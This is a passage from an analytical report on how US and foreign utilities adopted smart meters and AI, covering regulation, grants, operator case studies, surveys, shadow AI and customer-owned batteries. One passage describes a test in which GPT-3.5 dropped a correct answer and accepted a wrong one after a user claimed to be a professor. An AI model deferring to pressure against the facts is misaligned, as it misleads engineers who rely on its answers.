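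Regulation affected many of these factors at once. When software shortens an outage, customers receive most of the benefit. A regulator may fine a company for missing a reliability target but will rarely reward it for beating one. In most states, a company's revenue also depended on how much electricity it sold, so technology that helped customers use less could reduce that revenue. One utility cancelled a smart-grid pilot after its commission approved only a third of the rate increase it had requested, yet another company described a good working relationship with the same commission, so written rules alone can't explain the difference. *Smart Grid Adoption in a Regulated Industry* (2020), a presentation of related case studies, describes the rate-case model as "politicized and unpredictable".

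Dedrick and colleagues chose mostly early adopters, so the interviews show what people at fast companies credited or blamed but can't show that slower companies lacked those things. Some answers also contradict the boiler study. Staff at a few small utilities said their size let them try things without bureaucratic delay, and people at municipal utilities said they could invest without asking a regulator or satisfying shareholders.

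Strong's dissertation, the basis of his 2019 article *Impacts of diffusion policy*, has enough data to test such claims. It covers 1,805 American utilities from 2007 to 2014 and uses another hazard model, in which a utility counts as an adopter once 5% of its meters are advanced. By that measure, 625 utilities (35%) had adopted by the end of 2014. The raw adoption rates were 55% for cooperatives, 32% for investor-owned companies and 19% for municipal utilities.

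After allowing for size and other differences, Strong found that investor-owned utilities were about 2.5 percentage points less likely per year to adopt advanced meters than publicly owned ones. He suggests that the burden of seeking approval may explain this, which supports what the municipal managers told Dedrick and colleagues. Strong's finding is the opposite of the ownership result for the 2,400-pound boiler, but both can be true if the effect of ownership depends on the technology. Utilities chose a boiler when they already had to build a power station, and the larger private companies had engineers who wanted the new design. Advanced meters usually replaced meters that still worked, so the company had to persuade a commission that the replacement was worth the money. Cooperatives had a separate reason to adopt quickly, since reading a meter remotely saves more when customers live miles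 apart.

State support had one of the clearest effects. Strong identified nine states that backed advanced meters with measures such as mandates or guaranteed cost recovery. This support raised an investor-owned utility's chance of adopting in a given year by about 7 percentage points, which is large given that the average chance for all utilities ranged from under 2% in 2007 to 10% in 2013. The effect was smaller and not statistically significant when a single advanced meter counted as adoption, perhaps because guaranteed recovery matters most for the expensive step from a trial to a full rollout. States that chose to support meters may also have differed in other ways, so the policy may not account for the whole 7 points.

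Recent investment in an older technology held utilities back. Many already had meters that transmitted billing data in one direction. Strong's coefficient implies that if half of a utility's meters were of this kind, its odds of adopting the newer meters in a given year were less than a fifth of those of a similar utility that had none. He urges caution about this estimate because some companies were choosing between the two products at the same time, but it fits the boiler study, in which equipment that still worked delayed the purchase of something better.

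Competition had no significant effect on meter adoption, either in wholesale markets or where customers could choose their supplier. This seems to conflict with Dedrick and colleagues' finding that utilities facing retail competition were more eager to adopt new technology. One Texas retailer told them that it competed with 40 companies every day and was constantly introducing new pricing plans and services. But a retailer can win customers with a new price plan, while the company that owns the wires is still a monopoly, and it usually owns the meters too. Competition can therefore speed up the adoption of software for customers without changing grid equipment much.

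### When utilities moved quickly

The federal grants of 2009 are the best-documented case of utilities speeding up. The grants totaled $3.4 billion and funded projects that ran from 2010 to 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Smart Grid Investment Grant Program Final Report* (2017). The 99 projects had a combined budget of about $8 billion (U.S. Department of Energy, 2016), and recipients had to pay at least half the cost. Even so, T&D World's *To a Digital, Integrated Grid* (2016) reports that some utilities brought their plans forward by as much as five years.

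The grants helped 81 utilities install more than 16 million advanced meters. Only one of them had installed any before, and it had 200. Strong calculates that these meters made up roughly a third of the national increase during the programme. Without them, the advanced share of meters in FERC's 2014 data would fall from 40.5% to about 29.5%, almost exactly the level the country had reached two years earlier. This suggests that the grants sped up adoption by roughly two years. The estimate is crude because it counts meters that some recipients would have bought anyway and omits those that other utilities bought after learning from the funded projects. Strong couldn't estimate the effect statistically because every recipient adopted, leaving no non-adopters among them for comparison.

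A utility normally earns no return on the part of an asset that a grant pays for, so the grants reduced the profit available on each meter. Utilities took them eagerly anyway, which suggests that cost to customers and the risk of disallowance had delayed them more than a shortage of profitable investments had. One utility told Dedrick and colleagues that its commission encouraged it to apply and approved the project once the federal funding came through. Several recipients had also been testing similar technology for years and were ready to start.

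This equipment could control electricity as well as measure it. Strong reports that over 10.8 million of the funded meters could remotely connect or disconnect a customer, and that the projects installed about 408,000 devices for directly controlling customers' electricity use. The U.S. Department of Energy (2014) counted more than 8,500 automated switches on local power lines. So within a few years, when someone else shared the cost, utilities accepted equipment that could physically control the power supply. They mostly used it to carry out fixed instructions, which is a much smaller step than letting a learned model determine when the equipment operates.

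Federal money sped up some parts of these projects much more than others. Greentech Media's *8 Charts That Illustrate Progress on DOE’s Smart Grid Investment Grants* shows the meter projects 92% complete while those involving customer technology lagged, partly because they needed further approval from regulators. It also reports that the meter market boomed, then declined as the one-time money ran out. One manager complained to Dedrick and colleagues that policies "tend to create targets before the technology is ready", and Strong concludes that some support for meters was premature. Federal money has since helped pay for AI too. Consumers Energy received $20 million to put Utilidata's software on 18,000 meters.

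The threat of fines also made utilities move faster after the blackout of August 2003. The blackout affected 45 million people in eight American states and caused about $6 billion in losses, according to figures cited by Dedrick and colleagues. Investigators traced it partly to trees touching power lines in Ohio and to a control-room alarm system that failed without operators noticing. The industry's reliability standards were voluntary at the time. Congress passed a law in 2005 to make them mandatory, and from June 2007 companies running the bulk power system faced fines of up to $1 million a day for a violation.

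A utility can easily defend spending in a rate case when a binding rule requires it. Utilities had to show that they trained operators, cleared trees and maintained protective equipment, so the risk now lay with managers who waited. But the rules sped up only the work they required. They didn't require phasor units, which stayed rare until the 2009 grants helped pay for them, and they didn't authorise software to act in place of operators. The security standards that became binding over the following years made control systems more expensive to change once they were in service.

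Direct competition has pushed British energy retailers to adopt software quickly. Households can switch suppliers, and a retailer that lowers its costs can keep the savings or use them to cut prices. E.ON and EDF, two of the largest suppliers, each moved millions of household accounts within a few years to Kraken, a software platform developed by their competitor Octopus Energy. Kraken handles bills, payments and customer service, and it can also schedule electric car charging for customers who agree. It doesn't run the network, because separate regulated companies own the wires. A failed migration could have caused billing trouble like that of Central Hudson's customers, but it would not have cut off a town's power. The British case is therefore good evidence about office systems but only weak evidence about control rooms.

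A single state-owned buyer can move quickly. China's State Grid, which supplies most of the country, installed several hundred million digital meters in roughly a decade, without having to win over dozens of separate commissions. Researchers working with State Grid also reported that in late 2019 they installed a prototype for voltage control in a control centre in Jiangsu, on the east coast. The prototype used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and it was trained mostly on simulations of the grid.

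The Jiangsu prototype shows that a very large utility was willing to test a learned model close to operations in 2019. The important question is whether the software could change equipment settings without an operator's approval. The term "autonomous voltage control" doesn't settle this, because it can describe either an advisory tool or closed-loop control. The prototype's existence doesn't establish closed-loop control, still less that the method spread to other provinces.

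China's national targets also leave open how much authority an AI model should have over the grid. In September 2025, its planning commission and energy administration called for at least five specialised large AI models to be in deep use across the energy industry by 2027, along with ten or more demonstration projects. Companies could meet these targets with software that writes reports or forecasts demand. The targets are a sign of political pressure to adopt AI, which can quickly overcome budget delays.

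### Which delays come from safety

Of the five causes, only the security and reliability rules exist mainly to keep the system safe. They require utilities to test and record changes to equipment whose failure could black out a region. The rules could be less burdensome, but anyone simplifying them would need to ask how to keep the same protection.

Utilities prefer capital spending for purely financial reasons, which can lead them to choose an expensive machine over cheap software even when the software is safer. Budget cycles are mostly administrative. Dependence on suppliers comes from the structure of the market, though established suppliers may offer better-tested products.

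Disallowance is harder to classify because it is a financial rule that can also protect the public, even though it wasn't designed to. Its purpose is to keep customers from paying for bad decisions, and a regulator can reject a safe system because it cost too much. But fear of disallowance also makes managers ask whether a product works before they buy it. Utilities that avoided supercritical boilers also avoided a reliability problem, even if some were thinking mainly about cost.

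Governments can weaken all four of these causes even if AI becomes no more reliable. A commission can approve spending in advance, speed up trials or let utilities treat AI subscriptions as capital, and a legislature can offer grants. Strong's estimate for state support suggests that such changes can have a large effect. The effect would probably be largest on local distribution networks, where NERC's security standards mostly don't apply, so finance and procurement account for more of the delay.

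## How far has AI got inside utilities by late 2026?

AI has entered utilities despite the obstacles that slowed the adoption of meters and control software. By late 2026 it is common in their offices, and many utilities use it to inspect equipment and forecast demand. There are few documented cases at the two levels where a learned model proposes or carries out actions on the grid.

### Chatbots for manuals and plant documents

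PJM Interconnection runs the high-voltage grid in all or part of 13 American states and the District of Columbia. As the system operator, it balances supply and demand and instructs the companies that own the power lines. Its manuals and tariff are so long that staff usually ask an expert colleague where to find a rule. *Insights from PJM Interconnection’s Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes how PJM loaded these public documents into Microsoft's Copilot Studio and gave some employees a chatbot to search them. After several months of testing, PJM found the chatbot imperfect but thought it could make staff significantly more productive.

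Some utilities have gone beyond a pilot. NEETRAC, a research consortium of utilities and manufacturers at Georgia Tech, interviewed two American utilities in August 2025. *Understanding AI Adoption in the Power Industry* (Lee and Hernandez-Mejia, 2026) reports that one of them, a cooperative with fewer than a million customers, had made generative AI available throughout the company. It used a private language model that kept its data separate, and it had trained all its staff and its board in writing prompts. Employees used the model for tasks such as answering questions about power plant documents. The other utility, an investor-owned company with fewer than four million customers, relied on Microsoft 365 Copilot and was testing a specialised model on its own computers. In an internal survey, more than 60% of its staff called themselves AI beginners.

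Both companies did this within three years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, far faster than the country replaced its meters. An office subscription puts little money at risk and needs no crews or new equipment.

AI errors in office work can still mislead an engineer. Lee and Hernandez-Mejia show a test in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the frequencies used in a kind of industrial heating. When the user then claimed to be a professor and insisted on a wrong answer, the model apologized and accepted it. GPT-3.5 was several generations old when they presented this example in April 2026, so it is weak evidence about the tools utilities now buy. But it shows why an engineer who already holds a mistaken view is a poor check on a chatbot.

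### Inspection, outages and forecasts

Inspection is the advisory use with the most named adopters. Baltimore Gas and Electric worked with the chip maker Nvidia on self-flying drones that follow power lines and a model that looks for cracks, breaks and decay in poles and insulators. Engineers trained the model partly on artificial pictures, which they made by placing 3D models of the equipment at random in invented scenes and varying the defects. According to Lee and Hernandez-Mejia, the artificial pictures improved the model's performance by 67%, on a measure they don't name, and the system cut inspection from hours to minutes per line. Their source is an article on Nvidia's developer site, so the evidence comes from the technology's supplier.

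Lee and Hernandez-Mejia list Duke, PG&E, ComEd, Dominion and Southern Company as further adopters, and say PG&E did more than 300,000 inspections in 2024. The drones steer themselves, though a person still has to decide whether to send a crew. Lee and Hernandez-Mejia don't say in how many of the inspections a model judged the drone photographs and in how many a person did.

Utilities also use AI to plan for storms. According to T&D World, a company can combine satellite images, weather forecasts and vegetation records to find the equipment most at risk. Crews can then trim trees and move into position before the storm arrives. In an April 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, executives from 60 investor-owned utilities described outage management as one of their most mature uses of AI, along with inspection, monitoring the condition of equipment and early detection of faults. Planning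 and system design were less mature.

Forecasting has the longest history, and there are now new things on the grid to forecast. ERCOT, the system operator for about 90% of Texas's electricity demand, has to know how much energy is left in the state's batteries, because an empty battery can't help in a shortage. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two tools that ERCOT staff developed, one for battery charge and one for large customers whose demand is flexible. Each hour, both tools forecast the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and the next week in hourly steps. The forecasts average predictions from seven kinds of model, and a neural network designed for sequences adds a further forecast for some kinds of extreme weather. This use is clearly advisory, because staff consult the results on an internal website when they investigate problems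 in the market.

ERCOT also writes that it has "already deployed" machine learning to detect anomalies in market prices, but its detailed account describes a tool still in development. Most pricing anomalies come from faulty data entering the software that dispatches power stations. The checks in use in August 2025 followed fixed rules, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. A survey respondent at ERCOT could accurately have ticked "deploying" for the other project and "piloting" for this one, but someone who read only the summary would have counted both as deployed.

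ERCOT also lists about a dozen tasks where machine learning might help, including predicting which proposed power plants will get built. That would help planners deal with the long queue of projects waiting to connect to the grid. ERCOT calls its assessment preliminary.

PJM has been unusually open about projects that it abandoned. In 2019 it set up a team of volunteers to try machine learning alongside their normal jobs. One model forecast power flows between PJM and its neighbours, and did exceptionally well at some connections. PJM planned to use it, but ended the project because nobody had time to evaluate and maintain it. Another project looked for unusual bids in a market where a participant had defaulted, but an unusual bid is no proof of wrongdoing, and PJM had no procedure for following one up. A third showed analysts how anomalies in electricity demand moved across the map with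 a storm. PJM also dropped that project, because the pattern gave operators no guidance about what to do.

These projects ended because they lacked staff or produced information that nobody could act on, not because of a rate case or a security audit. These ordinary causes add to the five described earlier, and cheaper or more capable models would remove only some of them. Better AI might well reduce the work of maintaining a forecast, but it would not by itself settle how PJM should respond to an odd bid.

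Forecasting models also need maintenance once they are working. Walter and colleagues note that PJM's weekday peak demand fell by 10.4% on average from March to May 2020, the first months of the pandemic. A model trained on earlier years would have learned habits that people had suddenly stopped following. Demand patterns usually change gradually, and staff have to judge when a model has become inaccurate enough to retrain or replace with a backup.

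### What reaches the control room

PJM has tested one system that would count as approved action. In 2022 a line of violent storms knocked out equipment in the area of American Electric Power, a large utility. PJM ordered the utility to cut off some customers because one more failure could have set off a cascade of outages. PJM's tools suited the usual problem, in which one possible failure would overload one part of the grid. But that day 16 transmission lines or other facilities were out of service, and PJM had to guard against ten further failures while respecting several limits at once.

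PJM's researchers later designed a method for such cases. It first calculates how much demand to cut to relieve all the overloads together. A clustering algorithm, which groups items by similarity, then generates alternative sets of local lines that the utility could switch off to reach that amount. The method worked in tests, but PJM staff concluded in internal discussions that if the company ever adopted it, an operator would still have to verify each plan before sending it to a utility. As of November 2024, the method was still research and was not in use in the control room.

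PJM was just as cautious about a much more routine task. Its staff read outage tickets to work out whether a utility is about to switch on new equipment, which is slow and error-prone. A model could classify the tickets, but PJM left the job to people. Each utility wrote its tickets differently, and the text needed a lot of preparation before a model could use it.

ERCOT suggests that large language models could later take on a more ambitious role, reading data from the grid's sensors during an emergency and recommending actions, including cutting off customers. This is technically compatible with advice from CISA and ASD's ACSC not to let such models make safety decisions, since an operator would receive the recommendation. But an operator with a few minutes to prevent a blackout may have little time to question it. ERCOT itself warns that language models' probabilistic outputs limit their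 reliability in critical applications.

ERCOT also describes one way security rules slow AI. Companies in other industries often rent cloud computers for the heavy calculation that machine learning needs. ERCOT must follow NERC's security standards, and it says some of their definitions may have to change before it can properly use the cloud for the systems they protect. It could buy its own supercomputers but is concerned about the cost. This was less of a problem with older control software, which needs much less computing power. ERCOT says adoption has been slow partly because engineers can't easily see how a model reached its answer, and it hopes methods for explaining a model's output will help.

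Neither PJM nor ERCOT describes a learned model that changes equipment settings without a person's approval. The omission is meaningful because both are among the largest American system operators and were presenting their AI work. It is weaker evidence about utilities, which own the switches and transformers that such a model would operate. The two accounts are also one and two years old, and either company may have gone further since. San Diego Gas and Electric's protection against falling power lines does act without approval, but a system can act automatically without being a learned model.

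The best international evidence is older still and doesn't separate Europe from other regions. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* draws on a survey from late 2022 and early 2023 of 109 people in 26 countries, 58 of whom worked for system operators. The working group picked out five uses for their maturity and the interest they attracted: forecasting renewable output, judging whether the grid would stay stable after a fault, sorting alarms, inspecting equipment from images, and relieving overloaded lines. The first four inform people, while the last could involve proposing a switching step or a change in a power station's output, which would be approved action.

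CIGRE's published summary names no control room where any of this happens, and its survey covered applications that organisations were only considering as well as those in use. The summary describes the technology as support for human operators. So for Europe, as for North America, the public record shows that AI is used to advise operators and that there is serious interest in letting it act with their approval. The record doesn't show learned models running closed-loop control, but it can't rule that out, because utilities have no general duty to disclose how they control their equipment.

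### Why the surveys disagree

Attitudes toward AI have changed faster than its use in control rooms. Jeremy Renshaw, who leads EPRI's work on AI, told Utility Dive that executives who doubted AI even five years ago now use it in "innovative projects". Estimates of adoption vary widely. Deloitte found every utility in its sample piloting or deploying some form of AI. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026) found 62% using it "at scale". Utility Dive reports that National Grid Partners, National Grid's investment arm, found 42% planning targeted deployments over the next two years. NEETRAC researchers, who ran a small survey, describe AI "penetration" of 40% in some areas.

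| Survey | Organiser's interest | Who answered | What the question covered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, April 2026 (T&D World) | Sells advice to utilities | Executives from 60 investor-owned utilities in over 40 US states | Piloting or deploying each type of AI | Traditional 100%, generative 68%, physical 42%, agentic 38% |
| National Grid Partners, second annual survey (Utility Dive) | Invests in technology companies | 166 utility industry leaders | Plans for the next two years | 42% plan targeted deployments |
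| Cisco, 2026 | Sells network and security equipment | Over 175 decision-makers in 19 countries, at firms with revenue above $100 million | Current stage of AI adoption in industrial operations | 45% broad and 17% mature deployment |
| NEETRAC, April 2025 (Lee and Hernandez-Mejia) | Works for its member companies | 7 utilities and 5 manufacturers | AI skills and barriers | No overall adoption rate |

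The wording of Cisco's survey explains part of the disagreement. Cisco reached 62% by adding two answers, "broad deployment across multiple sites" (45%) and "mature, scaled deployment" (17%). If "at scale" means only the second, the figure is 17%, or about 30 respondents. Other answers support the lower figure. Only 18% said they were already seeing the results they most wanted from AI, and 44% reported little or no cooperation between the teams that run office computers and those that run operational technology. It's hard to see how AI could be thoroughly embedded in a company's operations when those two teams barely work together.

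Deloitte's 100% counts utilities that are "piloting or deploying" traditional AI, so a three-month trial is treated the same as a system that runs every day. Traditional AI could also include the kind of neural network that dozens of utilities used to forecast demand in the 1990s. The figures for newer technology are more informative, but they come from few companies. The 38% for agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision) amounts to about 23 utilities. Even if Deloitte had chosen its sample at random, the margin of error would be roughly 12 percentage points either way. The 38% could also include utilities whose agents only file invoices.

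A utility might have forecast demand with a neural network since 1997, given Copilot to its office staff and started flying inspection drones in three districts, without ever using a learned model in its control room. It could truthfully tell Deloitte that it was deploying traditional and generative AI, Cisco that it had broad deployment across multiple sites, and National Grid Partners that it planned targeted deployments within two years.

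The NEETRAC figures, 40% for operations and maintenance and 37% for grid planning, appear to be shares of research papers that involve AI. Lee and Hernandez-Mejia present them in a section on research trends, beside counts of academic publications. They conclude that both areas "are at 40% AI penetration" and that AI in power systems "is already here", which a reader could easily mistake for a finding about what utilities have installed.

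Respondents had reason to sound advanced, since few executives want to tell a consultant that their company has fallen behind. The organisers had commercial interests too. Pradeep Tagare, who heads investments at National Grid Partners, responded to its results by recommending that utilities work with AI start-ups, the kind of business his firm invests in. Cisco, which sells networking equipment, concludes that AI needs better networks. It also writes that wider use "requires shifting from human-in-the-loop workflows to machine-to-machine decisioning". CISA and ASD's ACSC advise the opposite for active control, and Cisco's statement describes what a supplier of industrial networks hopes will happen more than what its respondents reported doing.

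The surveys' answers about obstacles may still be fairly reliable, since respondents gain little by exaggerating difficulties. Cisco's respondents most often named cybersecurity (41%), trouble integrating AI with other technology (39%) and old infrastructure (32%). Compliance (24%) and budgets (22%) came last. This ranking seems to count against the earlier argument that financial rules explain much of the delay, but the sample covers 19 countries with different regulators and leaves out small firms. Staff may also mistake a project's absence from the capital plan for an integration problem. NEETRAC's interviews and survey point towards finance, because utilities and manufacturers said AI took so long to pay off that they struggled to justify it within near-term capital budgets. They also complained of incomplete data from meters and control systems.

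### Regulators ask for an inventory

On 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to list their uses of AI within 60 days and to report twice a year after that. The commission said the real extent of that use "remains unclear". Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reports regulators' concern that using AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure. State officials described the order as one of the first of its kind in the country.

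For now, the order requires disclosure and doesn't restrict any use of AI. The commission plans to use the companies' answers to decide what further regulation it needs, and it did not accuse them of doing anything wrong. Its chairman, Rory Christian, acknowledged that some investor-owned utilities already use AI and that customers may benefit, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*. Dennis DiBari of the Department of Public Service said that a failure or misconfiguration of AI in critical infrastructure "represents a new risk category" for the commission. Officials also mentioned privacy and models that generate false information. National Grid said it would provide the inventory.

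The companies had 60 days from the vote to file, until 16 November, so in mid-October they still had about a month left. Their inventories should be better evidence than any of the surveys, because every utility covered by the order has to answer under its own name to the commission that approves its rates. If the commission keeps its questions the same, the twice-yearly reports could track the spread of AI over time, as FERC's annual counts do for meters.

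The value of the inventories will depend on their categories. The commission wants to know how utilities use AI and what type it is, such as machine learning or generative AI. The type alone would reveal little about how close the AI comes to equipment. The companies will also have to decide what counts as AI, and one may list a 20-year-old forecasting program that another leaves out. The inventories will miss tools that employees use without telling anyone.

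In October 2026 Connecticut's Attorney General, William Tong, and its Consumer Counsel, Claire Coleman, who represents utility customers, asked the state's Public Utilities Regulatory Authority to open a similar review of utilities' AI use. Keller (2026) reports in *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* that they cited statements by Avangrid and Eversource Energy about adopting AI tools. "It's not a question of whether our utilities are using AI", Tong said, as quoted in WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*.

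The petition comes closer than the surveys to addressing levels of use. It calls for details of each AI system and its degree of human oversight, across customer service, operations, metering and power plant maintenance. Answers about oversight would show whether a model advises an operator or acts alone. Tong and Coleman also want information about outside vendors, whose products may contain AI that a utility did not build or seek out.

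## Does AI enter by routes that utilities do not control?

Surveys of AI in utilities mostly count what managers have approved or plan to approve. They can miss chatbots that engineers use without permission and AI features that suppliers add to software the utility already has. They also leave out batteries, car chargers, building controls and data centres, which belong to households or other companies but can change the load on the grid within seconds.

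### Staff who use unapproved tools

The best evidence on shadow AI, meaning staff using AI tools their organisation has not approved, comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 32 people from 27 organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Ten of the organisations were in energy, ten in water and sewerage, and seven in communications. Most participants were executives, senior managers or heads of digital and data teams.

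Participants from 26 of the 27 organisations reported shadow AI, the use of AI tools without the organisation's approval. The other organisation had blocked unapproved tools soon after ChatGPT became popular. Elsewhere, one participant thought that 80 or 90% of people used such tools, and another admitted to preparing a technical report with one. Staff mostly drafted documents, looked up regulations and wrote code. A few built their own systems that used a language model to answer questions about internal documents. Managers discovered these systems only when the builders wanted to share them.

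No participant knew of unapproved AI agents or of any safety-critical use. In every case they described, a person typed a request and read the answer. This is mostly office use, but it can become advisory use. If an analyst asks a chatbot to summarise a spreadsheet and passes the result to a planner, the chatbot has become an unrecorded source of advice.

Slow procurement is one reason for shadow AI, because it leads staff to find their own tools. A participant complained that with five-year planning cycles "you're not nimble enough to take advantage of an emerging technology". Another said that a company on a four-year regulatory cycle could miss an opportunity if it had not foreseen the investment early enough. Approved tools also cost money, while a public chatbot may be free. A utility with no approved chatbot may therefore have more unapproved use than one that bought licences early.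 But staff at several organisations kept using the public tools they were used to even after their employers bought licences.

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues identify three ways in which shadow AI weakens security:

- Boundary bypass occurs when staff send data to an outside service that the organisation can't monitor. Participants described colleagues uploading engineering drawings and regulatory submissions to public chatbots.
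- Unassessed capability expansion occurs when an approved product gains AI features, or when staff put it to a use that nobody reviewed.
- Loss of observability occurs when technically skilled staff install AI tools or build their own outside the approval process. The organisation then has no log from which to reconstruct what the AI did. One participant said that administrators "can install anything".

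The harm so far appears small. One organisation's monitoring software flagged more than 1,300 possible data leaks in a month, and another had a privacy breach involving personal information in code, but nobody reported a major incident. Participants tended to judge severity by whether customer data had leaked, which is a poor test for a utility because an attacker may find a substation drawing more useful than a list of customers.

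The interviews are stronger evidence that shadow AI is common than that it never reaches critical systems. A manager can see from network logs that staff are visiting ChatGPT, but many participants admitted that they couldn't see what happened on personal phones, so their accounts are weak evidence that there are no hidden agents. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks in one country and chose not to count how often each theme came up, so the study can't provide an adoption rate for Australian utilities, let alone American ones.

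### Features that arrive in updates

Embedded AI can enter a utility without staff breaking any rules. Suppose a water company subscribes to a document system. Before signing, its security team checks where the supplier stores data and who can open which files. A year later the supplier adds an assistant that can search and summarise everything a user is allowed to see. The release notes mention it, perhaps "embedded in small text", as one of the Australian participants put it. The assistant is on by default, and employees try it out.

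This skips the risk assessment that a new product would have received. The company signed no new contract and asked for no extra money, so nothing prompted anyone to repeat the review. A rate case wouldn't catch the change either, because the regulator sees only the cost of a subscription it has allowed before. Several participants in Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues' study described parts of this sequence. They said that suppliers turned on features themselves and that security teams had to catch up.

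An assistant can also get around controls that are working as designed. In one case, AI-generated analysis revealed what a colleague was paid, although nobody had opened a file without permission. The original review had covered who could read each document, but not what someone could infer from hundreds of them at once. Even a thorough review may not stay valid for long. One participant said that vendors "change the model whenever they want", so an assistant tested in March may run on a different model by June.

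Embedded AI features can make adoption figures too low or too high. A utility that hasn't noticed an assistant built into its software will leave it out of a survey, and New York's inventory order can't make a company list software it doesn't know it has. But a utility may also count as an adopter because it has an assistant that hardly anyone uses.

Most of the documented cases involve office software. Embedded AI could also reach operational technology, because CISA and ASD's ACSC report that some devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection for it to work. For example, suppliers are adding advisory models that predict changes in grid frequency. Some modern controllers also run small, pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads or keeping equipment in a known safe state, which can be closed-loop control. The agencies name no utility that received such a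 function without asking for it, so this route is plausible but has little public evidence to support it.

Operational technology also has a safeguard that office subscriptions lack, since updates to the bulk power system's more important control computers must pass checks that NERC requires. But the reviewer may not know that an update contains an AI model. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore advise operators to require vendors by contract to disclose any AI in their products and where the models are hosted, and to insist on being able to disable AI features. This is sensible for new purchases, but it does little for equipment that a utility bought ten years ago under a contract without those terms.

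### Equipment that belongs to customers

Customers' equipment can affect the grid even if the local utility adopts nothing. In a virtual power plant, a company uses software to coordinate devices such as home batteries and thermostats so that they supply power or cut demand together. The research firm Ohm Analytics counted more than 38 gigawatts enrolled in American virtual power plants at the end of 2025, according to pv magazine USA's *Ohm Analytics 2025 VPP market report reveals 21% growth in overall capacity* (2026). About a third was residential, including managed car charging. Wood Mackenzie's 2026 estimate for all of North America is 47.2 gigawatts, according to T&D World's *Virtual Power Plant Capacity Increases 25.9% Year-Over-Year to 47.2 GW*.

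California has the best-documented example of such devices acting together. During a heatwave, on the evening of 9 September 2026, home batteries there supplied a peak of more than 580 megawatts (Bonner, 2026, *Sunrun and Tesla deliver record 580MW to California grid amid heatwave*). According to Sunrun (2026), the largest American provider of home batteries, 110,000 Tesla Powerwalls supplied 517 megawatts and more than 30,000 batteries from other makers supplied 63, or 4.7 kilowatts for each Powerwall and about 2 for each of the others. Each battery is too small to matter to the grid, but 140,000 discharging at once are equivalent to a sizeable gas plant.

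Nobody approved each battery's discharge, so at the level of the device this was closed-loop control, but people and a fixed rule still determined when the batteries discharged. One of the two programmes, a state scheme called Demand Side Grid Support, calls on batteries when the next day's wholesale price exceeds $200 per megawatt-hour. In the other, the utility PG&E called the event. Neither Sunrun nor Tesla attributed the decision to a learned model. The event therefore shows how much power software run by outside companies can move, but it isn't evidence that AI was in control.

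The batteries depend on only a few companies. In a test on 29 July 2025, thousands of batteries started supplying power at exactly 7 pm, according to PG&E's *Power to the People*. *The Demand Side Grid Support Program* (Hledik, Peters and Lohiya, 2025), a study that Sunrun and Tesla commissioned, put their average output over two hours at 539 megawatts. Sunrun coordinated 361 megawatts of this and Tesla 174, but Tesla had made the batteries that supplied 459 megawatts, or 85%. A faulty update from Tesla could therefore affect batteries that Sunrun manages as well as those Tesla manages.

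By a rough calculation, if such a failure had switched all the batteries in the September event from discharging to charging at the same rate, the grid would have lost 580 megawatts of supply and gained 580 megawatts of demand, a swing of 1,160 megawatts. Brattle, the consultancy that carried out the 2025 study, calculated that 539 megawatts was about 1.9% of the Californian grid's net peak demand that evening (demand minus wind and solar output). That implies a net peak of about 28,400 megawatts, so the swing would have been about 4% of it. The swing is roughly equal to the output of one reactor at Diablo Canyon, California's nuclear plant, and grid operators plan for the sudden loss of a unit that large. The danger would grow with the number of batteries, and Hledik and colleagues expect the capacity enrolled in the state programme to rise from 700 megawatts in 2025 to 1,300 by 2028 if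 the programme continues.

Enrolled capacity is an upper limit on what would respond. Batteries in the state programme supplied 476 megawatts in the 2025 test, about two thirds of the 700 enrolled. The share may be different for the national totals, which consist mostly of commercial and industrial customers, but 38 gigawatts is still not a reliable estimate of how much could respond to a single command.

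These fleets have grown much faster than utilities' own equipment usually does. California's programme first accepted batteries in 2023 and reached 700 megawatts within three years. Sunrun (2026) reports that its customers enrolled in such programmes rose from about 20,000 in 2024 to more than 106,000 in 2025. Households had typically bought the batteries for backup power or lower bills, so a company needed only their consent and software to coordinate the batteries. A battery programme in Puerto Rico grew by 460 megawatts in 2025, after the regulator approved automatic enrolment.

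Governments and utilities still have some influence over this growth. Pilots, which have no permanent funding, make up 45% of American virtual power plants, and California has cut the money for its state programme. A utility can also set the terms on which it pays for power. But the utility doesn't write or test the software in a customer's battery, and the software's owner doesn't have to defend it in a rate case.

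Cars are starting to serve the same purpose as home batteries. Sunrun, Ford and Baltimore Gas and Electric have launched a programme in Maryland that draws power from parked electric vehicles. Data centres are larger and can abruptly change how much power they take from the grid without direction from a utility. In July 2024, after a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load switched to backup power, according to NERC. The data centres' protective systems followed fixed settings, without any AI, and grid operators had to deal with a sudden surplus of electricity.

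The clearest use of AI outside the utility is in buildings. RAND, an American research organisation, studied systems that automatically adjust heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings. In its model of a very cold week in Europe, these systems more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. Software that moved demand to cheaper hours had little effect on prices, but it improved reserves and prevented sharp fluctuations. Both kinds of software change electricity demand without needing a utility's approval. However, the benefits are only modelled, and the researchers warn that an AI could make erratic decisions in an emergency unlike anything in its training data.

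A RAND working paper suggests that other organisations' AI could make the grid harder to run even for operators who avoid it. The researchers ran thousands of simulations in which they gradually increased the number of grid operators using AI. Past a certain point, the whole grid's performance began to decline. Operators with AI chose from a wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to interpret and respond to the unexpected moves. This evidence comes from simulations, and it covers grid operators rather than battery companies or building managers. But operators who have refused AI would face a similar problem if AI models controlled when thousands of their customers' batteries charge.

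## Do other safety-critical sectors show the same delay?

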